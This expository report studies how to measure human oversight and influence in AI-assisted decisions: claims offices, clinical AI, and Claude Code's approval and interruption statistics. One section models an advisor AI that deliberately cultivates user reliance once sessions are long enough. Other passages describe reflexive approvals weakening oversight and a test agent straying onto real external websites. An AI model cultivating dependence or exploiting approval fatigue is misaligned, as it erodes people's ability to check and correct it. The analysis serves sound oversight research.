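*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) bounds the causal impact of AI-assisted decisions in a common situation, where an organisation ran a trial of one AI model and has since replaced that model. The method relies on the old trial and needs no new one. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The second is that people trust a model more when it is more accurate for the type of case at hand, so its correct predictions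 do more good and its mistakes do more harm.

The running example is a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia. The new model has a precision of 0.7 for such patients and diagnoses pneumonia correctly. Two older models, with precisions of 0.8 and 0.9, made the same diagnosis in the trial. Doctors would have trusted those models more, so outcomes with the 0.8 model set an upper limit on the expected outcomes with the new one. A third model wrongly diagnosed bronchitis, and outcomes with it can set a lower limit. Where no earlier model is informative, the method uses the best and worst possible outcomes as limits. In partly simulated data, these assumptions gave narrower bounds than earlier methods.

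An office worried about deference should hesitate over the second assumption, that trust follows accuracy, because the worry is that officers trust the AI regardless of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that compare average outcomes under the trialled models. These tests can rule out an assumption but not confirm it, and they don't cover how people will react to a model that nobody has trialled.

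### Influence across several decisions

Many workflows involve more than one exchange. An AI may recommend an inspection, an officer may order a different one, and the result may change what both do next. An early recommendation can then affect the outcome through several later human decisions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure the part of an action's effect that passes through a chosen person.

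Their main example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends a treatment at each step and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died. To find out how much a recommendation of treatment E would have helped by changing the clinician's behaviour, they compare three worlds:

1. The AI recommends E. The clinician responds, then and at every later step, as she naturally would.
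2. The AI recommends C, and everything happens as it really did.
3. The AI does what it did in world 2, but the clinician does what she would have done in world 1.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the patient's chance of survival in world 3 minus that in world 2, which is zero here because the patient died. World 3 is needed because the clinician's later decisions depend on how the patient and the AI would have responded to her earlier ones. An older method that uses only two worlds can attribute influence to a clinician who never overrides anything.

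Nobody can observe worlds 1 and 3, so the calculation needs a rule for inferring what would happen in one world from what happened in another. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat each decision as a function of the recorded situation and a random number, called noise. The noise represents everything else that affects the decision and is the same in all three worlds. They also assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible decisions have a fixed order and a larger noise value never moves a decision down that order.

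Suppose an insurance officer reviewing otherwise identical claims approves 20% of them when the AI recommends denial and 80% when it recommends approval. The noise can represent her leniency that day, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under noise monotonicity, she approves a claim if her leniency is above 0.8 when the AI recommends denial, or above 0.2 when it recommends approval. If she denied a claim as the AI recommended, her leniency was below 0.8. The opposite recommendation would have changed her decision if her leniency was also above 0.2, which has a probability of 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Without noise monotonicity, any probability from 75% to 100% would fit the same data.

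Logs cannot test this assumption, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce any pattern of observed behaviour, as Triantafyllou and colleagues prove for their setting. With more than two options, the analyst also has to choose how to order them. When the researchers deliberately used wrong orders in a simulation of six agents moving through a network, the errors were often large. The method also assumes that the noise in each variable is independent of the noise in every other. The phone call to the garage would violate this, since it reveals something that affects both the officer's decision and the outcome.

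In the sepsis simulation, the clinician was also a computer program. The researchers trained the AI on a slightly inaccurate picture of how well drugs work, so that the clinician had reason to override it, and varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. They then searched the cases in which treatment failed and found 9,197 single actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

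The average clinician-specific effect of the AI's actions fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. At a trust level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 40% of the AI's high-impact actions still had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent effect of a better recommendation therefore came from how the clinician would have reacted to it. The pattern held with five other randomly chosen sets of orders. These results show that the measure can recover a level of trust that the researchers had built in, but not that it would do so for real clinicians, whose reasons for overriding the AI are only partly recorded.

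A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), divides the effect of an action into the part that comes through later decisions and the part that comes through changed circumstances. In one simulated case, the patient died after the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation at step 10. Overriding it to give drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation would have had an 82% probability of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. An inquiry that credited the whole 82% to the override would overlook the later decisions that success also depended on.

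### Reliance that grows with use

Triantafyllou and colleagues fix the clinician's trust for the whole simulation. In Oberman's advice model, reliance changes from one round to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

Here εₜ is reliance in round t. It fades at the rate δ, and the message mₜ builds it up at the rate η(mₜ). The factor 1 − εₜ makes the gains smaller as reliance approaches 1. If every message builds reliance at the same rate η, reliance settles at η/(η + δ). With η at 2% and δ at 1%, a person would end up following the advice two thirds of the time.

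In each round the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. An office that hides some recommendations could therefore estimate ε. Officers disagree with a visible recommendation only if they would have disagreed unaided and also don't follow it:

disagreement when shown = (1 − ε) × disagreement when hidden

If officers in period B disagree with 20% of hidden recommendations and 4% of visible ones, ε is 0.8. The same calculation for the Dane County judge gives about 0.19. The model behind both figures simplifies by leaving out people who use advice to form a plan of their own. Oberman's example is a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

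Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the advisor says. For a goal u, in situation x, this is

W(x, ε) = max min V

V is the value the person can expect, by the standard of u. The minimum is over everything the advisor could say, and the maximum is over the person's own plans, which cannot depend on the advisor's messages. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a task she values, worth 1, and an easier one, worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the task she values. The worst possible advisor always recommends the easier one, so she can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, which is 0.2 when her reliance ε is 0.8.

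This definition follows a republican idea of freedom, that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By this definition, an officer who relies heavily on an excellent AI has little power, although Oberman's overall index of loss gives separate credit for helpful advice. The obvious objection is that the calculation assumes officers would rely on the AI just as much if its advice were as bad as possible. Officers who follow 80% of sensible recommendations would probably stop if the AI began to recommend nonsense. But they might not notice subtly bad advice, and an office could find out whether they would only by planting errors.

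The threshold of sixteen rounds, below which the advisor in Oberman's worked example never cultivates reliance, follows from two assumptions. People give higher approval to an advisor they already rely on, and a message designed to build reliance is slightly less useful and so earns less approval at the time. In the example such a message costs 0.1 in approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. That earns an extra 0.01 in each later round of the session, and the advisor values each round at 95% of the one before:

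gain = 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

A session of sixteen rounds recovers the cost of 0.1, but a session of fifteen does not. The gain is 0.102 over the fifteen rounds after the first in the longer session, and 0.097 over the fourteen in the shorter one.

The harm at that point is tiny. Only the first message is worth sending, so reliance rises to 1% and stops there. In a relationship with no end and no fading, Oberman's formula implies that the same advisor would keep building reliance for 64 rounds, until reliance passed 47%. The numbers are illustrative, and a real office would have to measure how quickly reliance grows.

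Oberman considers two safeguards. A cap on reliance that the conversation cannot change limits how much guaranteed value a person can lose, but it doesn't undo what the advisor has already caused. Resetting reliance after every fifteen rounds removes the incentive in this example. The reset is less promising for an office, because the officer still remembers earlier interactions after the AI's memory is cleared.

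The model also leaves out the decline of unaided skill, which could distort an office's estimate of ε. Suppose officers become worse at spotting errors, and their disagreement with hidden recommendations falls from 20% to 8% while their override rate stays at 4%. Their estimated reliance would then fall from 0.8 to 0.5, making them appear more independent when they had only lost skill.

### What to add to the log

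Hiding some recommendations makes several of these quantities measurable, but not all of them.

| Quantity | Ordinary log with final outcomes | Log with some advice hidden at random |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the officer's action on the payment decision | Yes, for kinds of claims on which officers have taken both actions | Yes, under the same condition |
| Effect of the officer's action on later outcomes, such as fraud | Only if nothing unrecorded influences both | On average for claims where advice changes the decision, if it never provokes the opposite one |
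| Average effect of advice on officers' decisions | No | Yes |
| How often officers defer | No | Within a range |
| Whether an officer deferred on a particular claim | No | No |
| Change in unaided judgement caused by using the AI | No | Only with a comparison group that hasn't used it |
| Effect that passes through later human decisions | Only with assumptions such as noise monotonicity | Still needs those assumptions |
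| Value that an officer can guarantee | No | Only if reliance would stay the same under bad advice |

The "yes" in the first row also requires enough overrides to count, and period B has only 40. To use the right-hand column, the office must record whether the officer could see each recommendation and how likely the software was to hide it. Otherwise the entry "AI recommends denial; officer denies" would look the same whether or not the officer had seen the recommendation.

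## How reliable the estimates are with real logs

The calculations for the claims office have so far treated the percentages in the log as exact probabilities. A real log is a sample, so its percentages differ from the underlying probabilities by chance. These errors cancel out on average for many statistics, but usually not for mutual information, because any accidental pattern in the table of actions and outcomes looks like a dependence between them. So if actions and outcomes are unrelated, the *plug-in estimate*, which is calculated directly from the counts, is too high on average.

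Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the size of this bias to a first approximation:

bias ≈ (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

Here a is the number of action codes, b the number of outcome codes and n the number of records. The formula follows from the bias in plug-in entropy, which is too low in small samples because they miss rare categories and so look more predictable than their source. This bias grows with the number of categories. Mutual information is the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the outcomes, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy has the most categories, so its estimate is the furthest below the true value, and subtracting it makes the mutual information estimate too high.

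With two actions, two outcomes and 500 claims for each recommendation, the bias is about 0.001 bits, which is far too small to affect the results for periods A and B. But if an office uses 20 action codes and 50 outcome codes, and the two are unrelated, they will still appear to share about 0.67 bits at 1,000 records and 0.07 bits at 10,000. An analyst who recalculated the figure as the log grew would see the estimated influence fall by 90%, even though the actions never had any influence. The formula is also rough at 1,000 records, because that is only one record per possible combination of codes. If all codes are equally common, the true bias at that size is about 0.78 bits.

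Weak relationships need far more data to estimate accurately than strong ones. Bâ simulates a motor-insurance portfolio in which three age groups and four levels of claim severity share only 0.014 bits of information. With 100 records, the bias is three times that value. With 500 records, it is still about 60% of the true value by the paper's formula, although Bâ calls it negligible from that point on.

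### Corrections and shuffle tests

The simplest correction subtracts the formula's value from the estimate. This requires the number of combinations that can occur, which can't be read from the log. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) notes that counting only the responses that appear in the data gives too few. Counting every cell of the table can give too many, as in periods A and B, where an override never ends in the recommended outcome and only two of the four combinations of click and outcome are possible. The plug-in estimate is then very slightly too low, and the standard correction would lower it further. The added error is harmless in a table of four cells, but not in one of 1,000 cells where the software rules out most combinations.

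Other corrections estimate the bias from the data. *Extrapolation* recalculates the estimate on halves and quarters of the log, fits a curve to the results, and extends it to an infinitely long log. *Shuffle subtraction* reassigns the outcomes to actions at random, which destroys any real relationship between them, and subtracts whatever information still appears. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues tested both on simulated neurons in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (2026). Estimates of joint information tended to remain slightly too high after extrapolation and to be slightly too low after shuffle subtraction. Shuffle subtraction removes too much because plug-in bias is largest when there is little information, and shuffled data contain none. Running both corrections therefore gives a rough range for the joint information.

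Their corrections worked well for estimating how much two neurons together reveal about a stimulus once the number of records exceeded 4 × S × R², where S is the number of possible stimuli and R is the number of possible responses per neuron. The equivalent question for an office is how much the recommendation and the officer's action together reveal about the outcome. With 20 codes each for the recommendation and the action, and 50 for the outcome, the rule would require 80,000 records, or 80 periods at the claims office. With five codes for each of the three, it would require 500 records.

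Estimates can be similar each time the analysis is repeated and still have a large bias. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), plug-in estimates varied by 0.148 bits between runs where data were plentiful relative to the number of categories, but by only 0.025 bits where data were scarce, which is also where the estimates were most biased.

Shuffling also provides a significance test. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffles the data 100 times and counts a neuron as informative only if the real estimate exceeds all 100 shuffled ones. A single such test on logs would pass about 1% of the time if action and outcome were unrelated.

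In an office, the analyst has to shuffle only among claims with the same recommendation. The officer in the earlier example always clicks the recommended option, and her click has no effect. If the analyst shuffles the whole log, the estimate is 1 bit for the real data and almost 0 for the shuffled data, so the click passes the test even though it has no effect. Among claims with the same recommendation, her click never varies, so shuffling changes nothing and the click correctly fails.

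### Actions that people rarely take

Capacity is harder to estimate than realised influence. Realised influence weights each action by how often people take it, so a mistake about the effect of a rare action barely changes the estimate. Capacity depends on the most informative mix of actions, and in the claims office overrides make up 40–50% of that mix, however few the officers make. An analyst therefore needs to know precisely what an override does, but the log for period B has less data on overrides than on any other action.

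*Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* identifies the crucial ratio for bias correction as the number of trials per stimulus divided by the number of possible responses. In an office, the equivalent ratio is the number of records per action divided by the number of outcome codes. Period B has 960 acceptances but only 40 overrides, so with 50 outcome codes there would be less than one override per code.

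Even with two outcomes, 40 overrides that all stood don't prove that the software never reverses one. If the true reversal rate were r, the chance of seeing no reversals in k independent overrides would be (1 − r)ᵏ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The next table applies this limit to 1,000 claims. Information is in bits per claim, and in the last column the override rate is fixed at its observed value.

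| Overrides, all of which stood | Upper limit on reversal rate | Capacity: estimate and lower limit | Realised influence: estimate and lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 1 and 0.94 | 0.72 and 0.69 |
| 40 | 7% | 1 and 0.81 | 0.24 and 0.21 |
| 4 | 53% | 1 and 0.30 | 0.04 and 0.02 |

The log provides less evidence about capacity as people intervene less often. If overrides fell from 40 to 4, the lower limit would drop from 0.81 to 0.30 bits even if the button always worked. If they fell to zero, any capacity from 0 to 1 bit would be consistent with the log. An office that published only the estimate would keep reporting 1 bit until somebody pressed the button and found it broken. Publishing only the lower limit would mean reporting a loss that may not have happened.

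These limits are also calculated from both kinds of recommendation together. If half of the 40 overrides were of recommended denials, the office has only 20 cases for estimating how often such overrides are reversed. The upper limit on their reversal rate is then 14%, and the lower limit on capacity is 0.70 bits.

Rare actions can also make capacity look too high. Suppose clicks have no effect, but officers have used two unusual action codes once each, and by chance one of those claims was approved and the other denied. In the plug-in channel, one code then always leads to approval and the other always to denial, so the estimated capacity is 1 bit, the highest possible value. The two claims would barely change the estimate of realised influence.

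When the logs contain too little data, the office can generate more with tests. If it sent 299 test overrides through a copy of the system and none failed, the upper limit on the reversal rate would be 1% and capacity would be at least 0.96 bits. The test would measure only how the software treats an override, not whether a manager later reverses real ones.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

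Corrected estimates can still be wrong, so an office might prefer a guarantee of the form "influence is at least this much, with 99% confidence". McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that such guarantees have a ceiling if they must hold whatever the true probabilities are. From n independent records, for n of at least 50, the guaranteed value will with 96% probability be no higher than

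2 ln n + 5

This is in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The ceiling is about 27 bits for 1,000 records and 34 bits for 10,000.

The reason is that a sample doesn't show how many different items it could have contained. Suppose an office has 1,000 letters to claimants, all different. They could come from an almost endless variety of letters, or from a fixed stock of 148 million equally likely ones. A thousand random draws from that stock would almost never include the same letter twice, so the log would look the same either way. But a letter from the stock can carry at most 27 bits of information. A method that is right 99% of the time in every case must also be right that often when the letters come from the stock, so it can't set a lower bound above 27 bits for the letters in the log.

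The theorem applies to every possible estimator. It places no practical limit on logs with few possible values, because mutual information can't exceed 1 bit with two outcomes or 4.3 bits with 20 action codes. It rules out guarantees of high mutual information for rich data such as text. An office would need at least 90 trillion records to guarantee that mutual information is at least 100 bits.

An analyst can avoid the ceiling by assuming something about the probabilities, for instance that the office uses only 50 outcomes, or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos give up the guarantee. Their estimator fits one model to the outcomes alone and another to the outcomes given the actions, then subtracts the second model's estimated entropy from the first's. On artificial data with a true value of 106 nats, it gave 104, while the best of six established estimators gave 62. This test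 was easier than real use because they tuned every method using the right answer, which an office wouldn't have. On pairs of English and German sentences, their estimator gave 55 bits for real translations and about −3 for shuffled pairs, whose true value is zero.

### Estimators for text and images

Counting fails when actions or outcomes are texts, because hardly any text occurs twice. Neural estimators instead train a network, often to distinguish real pairs of action and outcome from random pairs. The better the network can do this, the more strongly actions and outcomes are related.

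No estimation method works best in every case. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that use distances between neighbouring data points, networks that classify pairs, and models that learn to generate the data. With only a few dimensions, the neighbour-based methods were more accurate than the classifiers and needed much less computation. The classifiers worked with as few as 500 records if the true information was low, but couldn't measure high values. The generative models could measure high values, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little. Like a log full of accepted recommendations, one of the artificial test cases has a single dominant outcome and many rare ones, which makes the information per record vary widely.

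Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that there has been no accepted way to detect when neural estimators fail. Their protocol holds back some records and stops training when the estimate on those records peaks, since further training would only fit chance patterns in the training records. It then divides the data into two parts, three parts and so on up to ten, estimates the mutual information in each part, and averages the estimates for each number of parts. If the averages lie roughly on a straight line, the analyst extends the line to an infinite sample and reports the result with an interval. Otherwise, the analyst reports that the estimate failed.

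The protocol worked when a few underlying factors explained the relationship. In one test, pairs of 500-number records shared 4 bits through ten hidden factors, and 256 pairs were enough to recover that value. When the same 4 bits came from 500 hidden factors, about 100,000 pairs were not enough. On noisy images of handwritten digits, 16,384 pairs gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of 3.3. An officer's decisions may well depend on a few factors, such as the size of a claim and its credibility. The office would have to check this on its own data, because the tests used artificial data and images.

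### An estimator for language-model agents

The closest existing tool for workflow logs is EELMA, from *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026). It estimates an AI agent's realised influence from the text of the agent's interactions. An agent here is a language model that acts step by step, for example by clicking through a website.

1. For each step, EELMA takes the text of the present situation, the agent's action and a situation some random number of steps later.
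2. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small trainable layer compresses this to 32 numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
3. One network encodes the present, with or without the action, and another encodes the future. Training adjusts them to pick the real later situation out of a batch of 256.
4. The estimate is the average amount by which knowing the action improves the match with the real future.

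Song and colleagues checked EELMA on text versions of two puzzles. In one, the agent moves around a grid with boxes in the way. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks of different sizes between three rods. Both are small enough to calculate influence directly by counting moves and results in recorded games. EELMA's estimates for individual situations had a rank correlation of 0.80–0.94 with these reference values. However, the reference values have some plug-in bias of their own because they come from counts.

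The researchers then had a language model rephrase every description. Direct counting became inaccurate because it treats each new sentence as a new situation, and its typical errors were 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi. In the paper's main results, EELMA's errors were only 0.05 and 0.13 bits. But the appendix reports that EELMA's average for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi fell to 0.025 bits, against a reference of 0.295. A typical error of 0.13 bits is incompatible with an average that is 0.27 too low, unless the two calculations weight the situations differently, so the grid result is more reliable.

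They also tested whether agents with more influence do better at their tasks.

| Environment | Relationship between estimated influence and reward |
|---|---|
| Three of four kinds of website | Rank correlations of 0.83–0.94 |
| Online shopping site | None |
| All four websites together | Rank correlation of 0.39 |
| Airline customer service | The larger the model, the higher both were |
| Retail customer service | Reversed |

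In the retail tasks, every model failed more than 90% of the time. The smaller ones invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence. One model also scored highly on a copy of Reddit because it went to real external websites in 40% of its attempts. In an office, confused staff who trigger many kinds of system error could raise the estimate in the same way.

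In another test, the agent had to find login details and enter them. The estimated influence averaged 0.21 bits for valid passwords and −0.15 bits for invalid ones. True influence can't be negative, so the method's zero point is unreliable, and comparisons between an office's scores are more trustworthy than any single score.

To apply EELMA to an officer instead of an AI agent, the analyst would have to include the AI's recommendation in the text of the present situation, or the method would attribute the AI's influence to the officer. The text of the later situation would have to describe the final outcome without repeating the officer's words. If the letter to the claimant quotes her note, the network can match the two by their wording even when the note changed nothing. The office would also need reference values for people, for example from staff handling test claims in a copy of the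 workflow whose rules the analyst knows. It would have to wait for real claims to arrive, whereas Song and colleagues could generate 800 or 1,600 runs of a puzzle at will. Even then, the estimate would cover only realised influence, not options that nobody used, and an unrecorded phone call could still confound it.

### The same people, changing cases

The formulas for bias and for the reversal limit assume that records are independent. Claims handled by the same officer are not independent, because her habits and permissions affect all of them. If one senior officer made all 40 overrides in period B, the log contains no evidence that a junior officer's override would stand.

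A standard adjustment divides the number of records by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per officer and ρ is the correlation between two claims by the same officer. With ten officers, 100 claims each and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 168 independent ones. If every override stands, the 95% interval for realised influence in period B widens from 0.19–0.30 bits to 0.14–0.41. The same adjustment gives an interval of 0.60–0.84 for period A, so the fall between the periods is still clear. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can repeatedly resample officers, with all their claims, instead of single claims, though this works poorly with few officers.

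Differences between officers can also make code and outcome share information when there is no influence. Suppose one officer always uses the code "fast track" and 90% of her claims end in payment, while a colleague always uses "full check" and 50% of his do. If they handle equal numbers of claims, code and outcome share 0.15 bits, even if the difference in payment rates comes entirely from the claims they receive. Shuffling within each officer's claims would reveal this, because the estimate would stay at 0.15. If officers decide in streaks, shuffling single claims breaks up the streaks, so the test finds significance too often. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* uses cyclic shuffling in its significance test, which keeps streaks intact by shifting one whole sequence relative to the other.

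A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in control. Suppose officers override 4% of recommendations on small claims and 20% on large ones, and all overrides stand. With equal numbers of each, realised influence averages 0.48 bits per claim. If small claims grow to 90% of the total, the average falls to 0.29 bits, even though officers override each kind at the same rate as before. The analyst can avoid this by estimating influence separately for each kind of claim and averaging the results with the weights from the baseline period.

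Each software version also needs its own estimate. If one version let every override stand and the next reversed them all, a log with equal numbers of overrides from each would show a 50% reversal rate and a capacity of 0.32 bits, the same as in period C. The true capacity would be 1 bit under the first version and 0 under the second. But splitting the log by version, officer and kind of claim leaves fewer records in each group, which increases the bias and leaves fewer overrides to estimate from. With 100 groups of ten claims, two possible actions and two possible outcomes, unrelated actions and outcomes would appear to share about 0.07 bits.

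Free text adds another source of drift, because a person or a model has to turn letters and comments into codes. Suppose an officer's choice completely determines which of two equally common outcomes occurs. If the coding of her choice is wrong at random in 10% of cases, the measured information is 0.53 bits instead of 1. Replacing the coding model with one that errs in 5% of cases would raise the figure to 0.71 bits, even though her influence had not changed. Errors can also inflate the figure, for example when a coder who knows that a claim was paid reads an ambiguous comment as an argument for paying it. The office should therefore code every period with the same model, hide the outcome from it, and have people check a random sample of its codes.

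### A procedure for reporting

An office could handle these problems by following the same steps each time.

1. **Fix the definitions first.** Before looking at the results, write down the action codes, outcome codes, time horizon and periods, and record which software version handled each claim.
2. **Count before estimating.** For each kind of claim, recommendation and version, list how often officers took each action and how many officers did so.
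3. **Refuse where overlap fails.** Set the minimum in advance. An office that wants to rule out a reversal rate above 10% needs at least 29 overrides with no reversals. Where there are fewer, it should publish the count and "not estimable", and leave that group out of any total.
4. **Compare like with like.** Draw samples of equal size from each period, so that a longer log doesn't lower the bias by itself, and keep the baseline mix of cases.
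5. **Publish the correction and the interval.** Give the plug-in and corrected estimates, the result of shuffling within groups, and an interval that allows for repeated records from the same officer.
6. **Change the categories.** Repeat the estimate with coarser and finer codes. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* warns that estimates can keep rising as an analyst adds categories, without ever levelling off. If the direction of a change between periods depends on the codes, the office should report that it found no clear change.

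Suppose the 40 overrides in period B included 20 for each of the two kinds of recommendation, and none concerned a claim the AI had marked as fraudulent. The office could not publish separate capacities, because each kind needs at least 29 overrides. If it had decided in advance to pool the two kinds, it could report a realised influence of 0.24 bits per claim, with an interval of 0.14–0.41, and a capacity of at least 0.81 bits if overrides are independent and equally likely to stand. Both figures would cover only claims without a fraud mark. For marked claims, the office would list capacity as "not estimable: no overrides".

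## Approvals, interruptions and other indicators from deployed systems

AI companies already publish figures on human oversight, drawn from logs far larger than any claims office has. They usually count events such as approvals and interruptions, or have a language model read and rate the logs, and they rarely estimate anything in bits. Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software for a person.

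### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A *turn* starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. At the time, users had to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command, unless they switched on automatic approval.

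| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

A more worrying interpretation also fits, which is that users may interrupt more often while stopping fewer bad actions. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. With automatic approval, she can stop it only by interrupting. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain an action she would want to stop. When approving by hand, she refuses eight of these actions and interrupts the other two. After switching to automatic approval, she notices and interrupts only five. Her interruptions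 have risen from two to five, but the number of bad actions she stops has fallen from ten to five.

The overall interruption rate could rise even if users behaved the same way within each mode. If users interrupted 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval, increasing the share of turns with automatic approval from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would test this explanation.

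Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Some interruptions are not overrides. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to give corrections or missing technical context in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

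Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. An interruption rate measures how often people do intervene. It shows that some people are watching, but not whether they could stop a harmful action in time.

An independent dataset shows a different trend. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and this rate was stable over time. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. The interruption rate can therefore stay level while people hand over much more of the work.

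Users also objected to 45.7% of turns after the turn had ended, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would have missed about nine in ten objections. However, a language model identified these later objections, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking its labels at face value.

### What an approval rate of 97% shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real" (Willison, 2026).

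If every rejection takes effect, realised influence is at most 0.19 bits per permission request and 0.96 bits per plan, out of a capacity of 1 bit for each. The low figure for permission requests doesn't establish that users are inattentive. A 97% approval rate could mean that 3% of commands are objectionable and users reject exactly those, or that 10% are objectionable and users catch three in ten of them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which commands deserved rejection, as in Anthropic's test, where paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The plan figure is also ambiguous, because people may reject a plan they mostly like in order to refine it.

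Users who approve actions quickly may still review the agent's code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An approval log alone would make these developers look careless. A code-review log can't replace it, though, because an action such as deleting data or reading a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who weren't.

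The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped receiving requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off, so they contributed few or no decisions to the 97%. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to a new mode in which software, rather than the user, checks each action. The share of sessions with automatic approval has partly reflected that default since then, so a difference between July and September may not show a change in users' trust.

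### Fewer interventions, and a human somewhere in the loop

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions alone is ambiguous, like the falling overrides in period B of the claims office, but the rise in success is some evidence that the AI had improved.

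This evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. If staff had become less attentive, they would have complained about fewer errors, and some failures might have looked like successes. The success figure also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session. To compare the two, an organisation would need both figures for the same kinds of task, and a measure of success that doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem.

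Anthropic sampled 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as searching a database or sending an email) made by agents that other companies build on its models. Claude classified 73% of them as having a human involved in some way. Anthropic considers this an upper limit because manual checks found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. The limit applies only to involvement visible in the transcript, since a customer's staff may also review the agent's work later, outside the data Anthropic can see.

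The measured rate of human involvement also depends on whether agents or tool calls are counted. If nine supervised agents make 10 tool calls each and one unsupervised agent makes 910, humans are involved with 90% of the agents but only 9% of the calls. The rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Claude judged that humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

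### Crediting decisions to people

Counts of interventions ignore what each one was about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring who decides what. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a language model worked through three steps:

1. List all the meaningful decisions.
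2. Label each one as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. Attribute each decision to the user or to Claude.

Each session had two scores, the user's share of planning decisions and their share of execution decisions. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

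To check its classifiers, Anthropic compared the model's description of each session with automatic records. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. This supports the labels for the type of work, but a record of changed lines doesn't show whose idea the change was. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions. However, two models can make the same mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish whether the classifiers are right.

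The number of actions per turn gives some indirect support for the attributions. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when the model attributed over 80% of the planning decisions to Claude, and about eight when it attributed over 80% of the execution decisions to the user. One would expect this pattern if the attributions reflected real differences in who was directing the work.

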